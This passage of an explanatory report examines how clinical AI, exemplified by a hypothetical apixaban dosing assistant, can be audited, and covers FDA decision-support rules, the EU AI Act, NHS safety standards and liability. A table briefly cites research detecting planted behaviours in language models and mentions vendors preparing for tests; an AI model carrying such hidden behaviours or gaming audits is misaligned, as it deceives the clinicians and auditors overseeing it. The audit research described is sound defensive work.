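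They also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Auditors can use these to decide where to look. If a developer's tests included few patients over 80, an auditor with limited time could start by testing the model on that age group.

### The argument for testing from outside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The same training data can produce models that behave differently, so auditors can establish what the finished product does by querying it, but not by inspecting the data. They can also use the same test on different products and keep using it after a vendor changes the model. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

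The argument is especially strong in medicine, because an incorrect dosing rule inside a model harms a patient only if it affects the output. On this view, outside testing should find most clinically important faults. That is plausible for common errors and for groups that auditors think to test, but none of these studies measured what share of clinically important faults outside testing finds.

Cen and Alur accept that outside tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. They therefore agree with Casper and colleagues more than the title of the latter's paper suggests.

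They also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which makes clear who has to prove what. Suppose the standard allows wrong doses in at most 1% of cases, and an auditor tests 500 cases. If the auditor presumes that the assistant meets the standard, the auditor needs to find at least ten errors to reject that presumption at the usual 5% significance level. If the vendor has to prove that the error rate is below 1%, the assistant can make no more than one error. With two to nine errors, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof.

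### Faults found at each level of access

| Access | Faults found | Audited system |
|---|---|---|
| Designed queries | Advice that changed with race, income, housing or sexual orientation (Omar and colleagues) | Language models answering clinical questions |
| Designed queries | Planted flaws in 23 of 24 models (Liu and Yang) | Stroke prediction models |
| Queries outside the chat format | Planted behaviours in up to 58% of attempts (Sheshadri and colleagues) | General-purpose language models |
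| Predicted probabilities | Reliance on discharge-related words (Cho and colleagues) | A discharge prediction model |
| Internal activity | Reliance on the formatting of notes (Mu and Chen) | Models predicting death after discharge |
| Training data | Hateful and abusive content (studies cited by Casper and colleagues) | Widely used training datasets |

None of these studies shows internal access revealing a dangerous error in a clinical assistant's advice that good outside testing had missed. That may be because researchers have rarely looked. For now, a hospital has more reason to pay for well-chosen test cases than to insist on seeing the weights. It should ask for deeper access when outside tests reveal a fault whose source nobody can find, or when it suspects that the vendor has prepared for the test.

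Vendors often object that deeper access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses on the vendor's own servers without copying the weights, or work at the vendor's offices under confidentiality agreements, as inspectors and financial auditors do in other industries. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had. A hospital can't judge a finding of "no serious errors" without knowing the auditors' level of access, how many cases they tried and who chose those cases.

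## What American and European rules ask for

A vendor that won't let an auditor inspect its dosing assistant may still have to disclose something in order to sell it. How much depends on how the law classifies the product. In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a medical device, and the FDA can demand evidence about it before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets all four of these criteria:

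1. It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as facts about a patient or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

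The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance is not binding, and a vendor may satisfy the statute in another way. Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but as a device under FDA oversight. The government can also withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

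### What counts as the basis of a recommendation

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends four kinds of information. The middle column shows what a vendor might supply for an apixaban assistant.

| FDA recommendation | Apixaban assistant | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | Helps prescribers choose a dose for adults with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation | Transparency |
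| Required inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Age, recent weight, recent serum creatinine and a full list of other drugs | Transparency |
| Plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software | A language model that searches drug labels, with test results for each age group | Transparency |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data | "Creatinine 1.2, below the threshold of 1.5. No weight recorded in the past year." | Explainability |

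The first three disclose facts about the product that would be the same for every patient, and only the fourth concerns the person being treated. The FDA adds that professionals will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's details to a guideline's criteria.

None of this requires anyone to follow the calculations inside a neural network. A developer can summarise the software's general approach as "AI/ML techniques", with as much detail as suits the user. The FDA expects an adequate plain-language account however complex or secret the software is. A language model that nobody can interpret can therefore qualify for the exemption.

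In one of its hypothetical examples, the FDA comes close to asking for a faithful explanation. The software in the example suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the fourth criterion because the professional can't tell which facts from the record it considers, whether the developer kept the validation data separate from the development data, or which key variables influenced the recommendations.

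A vendor can easily supply the last of these for a points score. For a language model, a written rationale is poor evidence of what influenced the answer, so a conscientious vendor would have to run counterfactual tests. The FDA does not say how a vendor should prove that the variables it lists influenced the answer, so a list that is merely plausible might pass.

In another example, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because the user can't read the full reports and the software doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient. A language model with retrieval could do better here than many older tools because it can link each statement to a passage.

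The FDA also wants developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and keep further detail available, to avoid overloading the reader. This partly addresses the complaint that clinicians had no time to read HTI-1's source attributes. But the FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing, and without it nobody knows whether clinicians understand the information.

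### Why urgent decisions fall outside the exemption

The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. It bases this position on automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because the software gave no prompt, and both errors are more likely when a decision is urgent.

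Software can avoid FDA enforcement if it estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but not if it predicts such an event within 24 hours. Software that gives advice on chronic back pain may also qualify, but software that gives advice on back pain after an accident does not. Software that sounds an alarm for sepsis counts as a device.

FDA officials explained at a town hall in March that time pressure used to count under both the third and fourth criteria but now counts only under the fourth (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The FDA has relaxed its enforcement of the third criterion for some software, but only if the software meets the other three. An urgent tool fails the fourth, so it does not benefit.

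The exclusion makes sense, but it depends on how urgent the patient's condition is, not on how busy the clinician is. Long-term stroke prevention is not an emergency, so an apixaban assistant can qualify for the exemption even if the prescriber spends only thirty seconds on its answer. The FDA's examples of exempt software assume a professional with "sufficient time and training". Under the statute, the software must be meant to enable clinicians to review the basis for its recommendations, but the vendor doesn't have to show that they do so or that they catch errors when they do. Many clinicians in the experiments with planted errors did not catch them.

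### Testing the apixaban assistant

The assistant should meet the first criterion. A single creatinine result is medical information, whereas continuous readings from a sensor would be a pattern.

The assistant is less certain to meet the second criterion. The drug's label clearly counts as medical information, but the FDA expects other sources to be independently verified as accurate and complete, and nobody can verify everything a language model learned in training. An assistant that retrieves the current label is more likely to meet the criterion than one that answers from memory.

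The third criterion covers software that offers options rather than directives. A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation would meet it, but "give 2.5 mg" would not, because it is a specific treatment output. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its list of exempt functions also includes recommendations on a prescription drug that are consistent with the drug's current label. Both provisions seem to cover a tool that applies the label's dosing rule.

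They don't fit the actual advice well, because the only appropriate dose was 5 mg. The FDA's criteria concern what a software function is intended to do, so one wrong answer would probably not change the product's legal status, though a pattern of wrong answers would make it harder to claim that the function follows the label.

On the fourth criterion, the assistant as described fails. It mentioned advanced age and kidney function, but it did not name the label, give the thresholds or mention the patient's weight. A version that followed the FDA's recommendations might show this next to its answer:

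| Label criterion for the lower dose | This patient | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | 82 | Yes |
| Weight 60 kg or less | 70 kg | No |
| Serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | 1.2 mg/dL | No |

A clinician who saw this table beside a recommendation of 2.5 mg would have a good chance of noticing the contradiction. Even if the model wrongly put "Yes" in the last row, the clinician could see the mistake from the numbers beside it. The fourth criterion can therefore lead to the kind of checkable claim that seems most likely to help a prescriber.

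It works less well for an assistant that answers any clinical question. Nobody could list the inputs required for every question, and a reader learns almost nothing from the intended use "answers clinical questions".

If the software qualifies for the exemption, the FDA does not check its doses before sale, and disclosure to clinicians in effect replaces the regulator's review. This gives vendors a commercial reason to disclose, which will matter more once HTI-5 ends the requirement for source attributes. But none of the four recommendations includes an audit log, so a vendor could follow them all and leave an investigator with no record of what the software advised.

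The FDA is reconsidering how to regulate generative AI that counts as a device. In August, it sought comments on a discussion paper covering risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). By those criteria, an assistant that orders apixaban would rank as riskier than one that only suggests a dose. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the approach but wants the FDA to leave out software that the statute exempts. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments.

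### The EU AI Act

European device law has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software meant to inform treatment decisions normally needs assessment by an independent body before sale, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI in such devices as high-risk. The same apixaban assistant could therefore be exempt from device regulation in the United States and high-risk in Europe. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't intend for medical use may fall outside both sets of rules, even if doctors use it every day.

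The Act places duties on providers, who develop the system, and on deployers, who use it professionally. The deployer will usually be the hospital.

| Article | Main duty | Property |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers must build the system so that it records events automatically | Auditability |
| 13 | Providers must make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output | Transparency and explainability |
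| 14 | Providers must design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Explainability, plus the power to intervene |
| 26 | Deployers must appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs | Auditability, plus the power to intervene |
| 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions to the people affected | Explainability |

Article 12 is the clearest auditability requirement in these rules, but it largely leaves open what the log must contain. The log has to help people identify risks and monitor the system after sale. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A medical provider could record the time and model version of each exchange, omit the retrieved documents, and argue that it had complied. An investigator could not then find out whether the assistant had read an old apixaban label.

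Article 26 requires hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. If the patient has a stroke after four months, the log should still exist if the hospital investigates at once, but it may be gone if the family complains in the eighth month.

Article 13 combines several properties in one sentence, which requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". "Interpret" here means making sense of the result, which is closer to explainability than to following the model's process. Most of the article's detailed duties are disclosures. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups and its data. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output,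 but only "where applicable". A provider could read those words as permission to sell a system that provides no explanations. The article also does not require explanations to be faithful.

The deployer is normally the hospital, so the wording also doesn't specify whose understanding is required. Instructions that are clear to a hospital's technical staff might mean little to the doctor who prescribes apixaban.

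Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong. The power to reject an answer is more valuable, but it only helps someone who has noticed the error. Article 26 requires hospitals to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention giving them time.

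Article 86 gives people a limited right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which in health care include triage of emergency patients, eligibility for public health services, and pricing of health insurance. It does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient whom triage software sent to the back of the queue might therefore have the right, but the patient on half the labelled dose of apixaban would have to rely on the doctor's ordinary duties to inform patients. Even in triage, the hospital could give the required explanation without tracing how the model produced its score.

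Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the amendments of 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Systems already on sale by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear how often a vendor could replace the language model inside a product before that counted as a significant change.

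Medical devices may never come fully under these articles. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would stop most high-risk duties from applying to them directly and leave the EU to add similar requirements to device law.

### Safety cases in England

In England, two mandatory clinical risk management standards cover health software in the National Health Service. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy the software. Both standards require the organisation to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log of the ways the software could harm patients. The organisation must also write a safety case, which sets out the evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable.

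For the apixaban assistant, the hazard log should include under-dosing and controls for it, such as showing the label's criteria or having a pharmacist review reduced doses. After the patient's stroke, an investigator could check whether anyone had foreseen the error and whether the promised controls were working. The standards make an organisation's safety work auditable, but they do not require an interpretable model, and a hazard log does not replace a record of what the assistant told a particular doctor.

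### Who answers for an error

Agyei distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. The wrong dose of apixaban could involve all four. A court might award damages, a medical board might discipline the doctor, the hospital might withdraw the assistant, and a regulator might investigate its maker. These bodies could disagree about who was at fault.

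The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 policy holds physicians professionally accountable even when an AI system is a black box. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association objected that the policy created a new duty and made the physician solely liable, Law360 reported. The AMA preferred shared liability. Medical boards discipline doctors but don't award damages, so the policy doesn't determine who pays them, but a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful doctor should do.

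The AMA published its own framework in October 2026. The framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, and in it the AMA argues that physicians shouldn't be the last barrier against harm when much of the system is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, under which a customer agrees to cover a vendor's losses from claims (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). With such a clause, a hospital could have to pay for a fault in a model that it was never allowed to inspect.

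Dividing responsibility this way would suit the apixaban case. The physician would be responsible for not comparing the dose with the label, the developer for a model that treats one criterion as enough, and the hospital for a chart connection that supplied an old weight. This division would also require a log, because without one nobody could tell these faults apart.

In November, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. The AMA would hold a hospital or insurer responsible for a harmful error caused by a product whose use it required. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory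 results or an outdated diagnosis, where the physician may be unable to check what data the software received.

That example makes a good case for protection, but the words "as intended" could remove much of it. To use the FDA exemption, a vendor must intend that professionals review the basis of each recommendation and do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. A physician who accepted 2.5 mg without opening the label would arguably not have used the product as intended. The protection would then fail in the most common kind of case, where a busy doctor trusts a fluent answer.

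Licence agreements can have the same effect. Bettelheim and Owens describe a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. One case in one state does not establish a general rule. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim and Owens that courts around the country are now finding AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

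European law is moving some of the burden to manufacturers. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Vendors also have a reason to keep logs and test results, because they would find it harder to defend themselves without them.

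### Duties and access

Whether a duty is fair to a clinician depends partly on what the clinician can see, which varies widely across the duties in American policies and proposals.

| Duty | What the clinician needs | Does the clinician have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the advice against the patient and the label | The chart, the label and a few minutes | Usually, apart from the time |
| Notice that the model used wrong or missing data | The facts the software sent to the model | Only if the product displays them |
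| Say how the model reached its output | Repeated tests of the model, or evidence from its internals | Almost never |
| Find and reduce discrimination by the model | Its answers for many comparable patients | No |

The last duty comes from the federal nondiscrimination rule. In a 2024 document on its AI principles, the AMA says the rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and mitigate discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor sees only one answer per patient and can't know what the model would have advised if the patient's race or income had been different. Omar and colleagues found such differences in advice by comparing answers to many versions of the same cases. Hospitals could run a smaller version of that test and developers a larger one, so the main duty should fall on them. Doctors could reasonably be expected to report suspicious answers.

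The federation's demand that physicians interpret how the model reached its output is also misplaced, since their answers would mostly be guesses. They can check the dose, however, because the label is public and the patient's details are in the chart. Prescribers had that duty long before language models, and they don't want to give it up. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) describes a profession that has adopted new tools throughout its history while preserving its core responsibilities. If physicians keep final authority over the dose, they can hardly disclaim responsibility for an error that a glance at the label would have revealed. Their claim to protection is stronger when the product hid the source of the error, such as an outdated weight or an instruction in the system prompt.

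Physicians also can't see when a vendor changes the model. In June 2026, the AMA said it would press for regular audits of the AI tools that health plans use to review care, including audits after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines. Audits after such changes would be at least as useful for the decision support that physicians use, because an update could introduce a dosing error without changing how the prescriber's screen looks.
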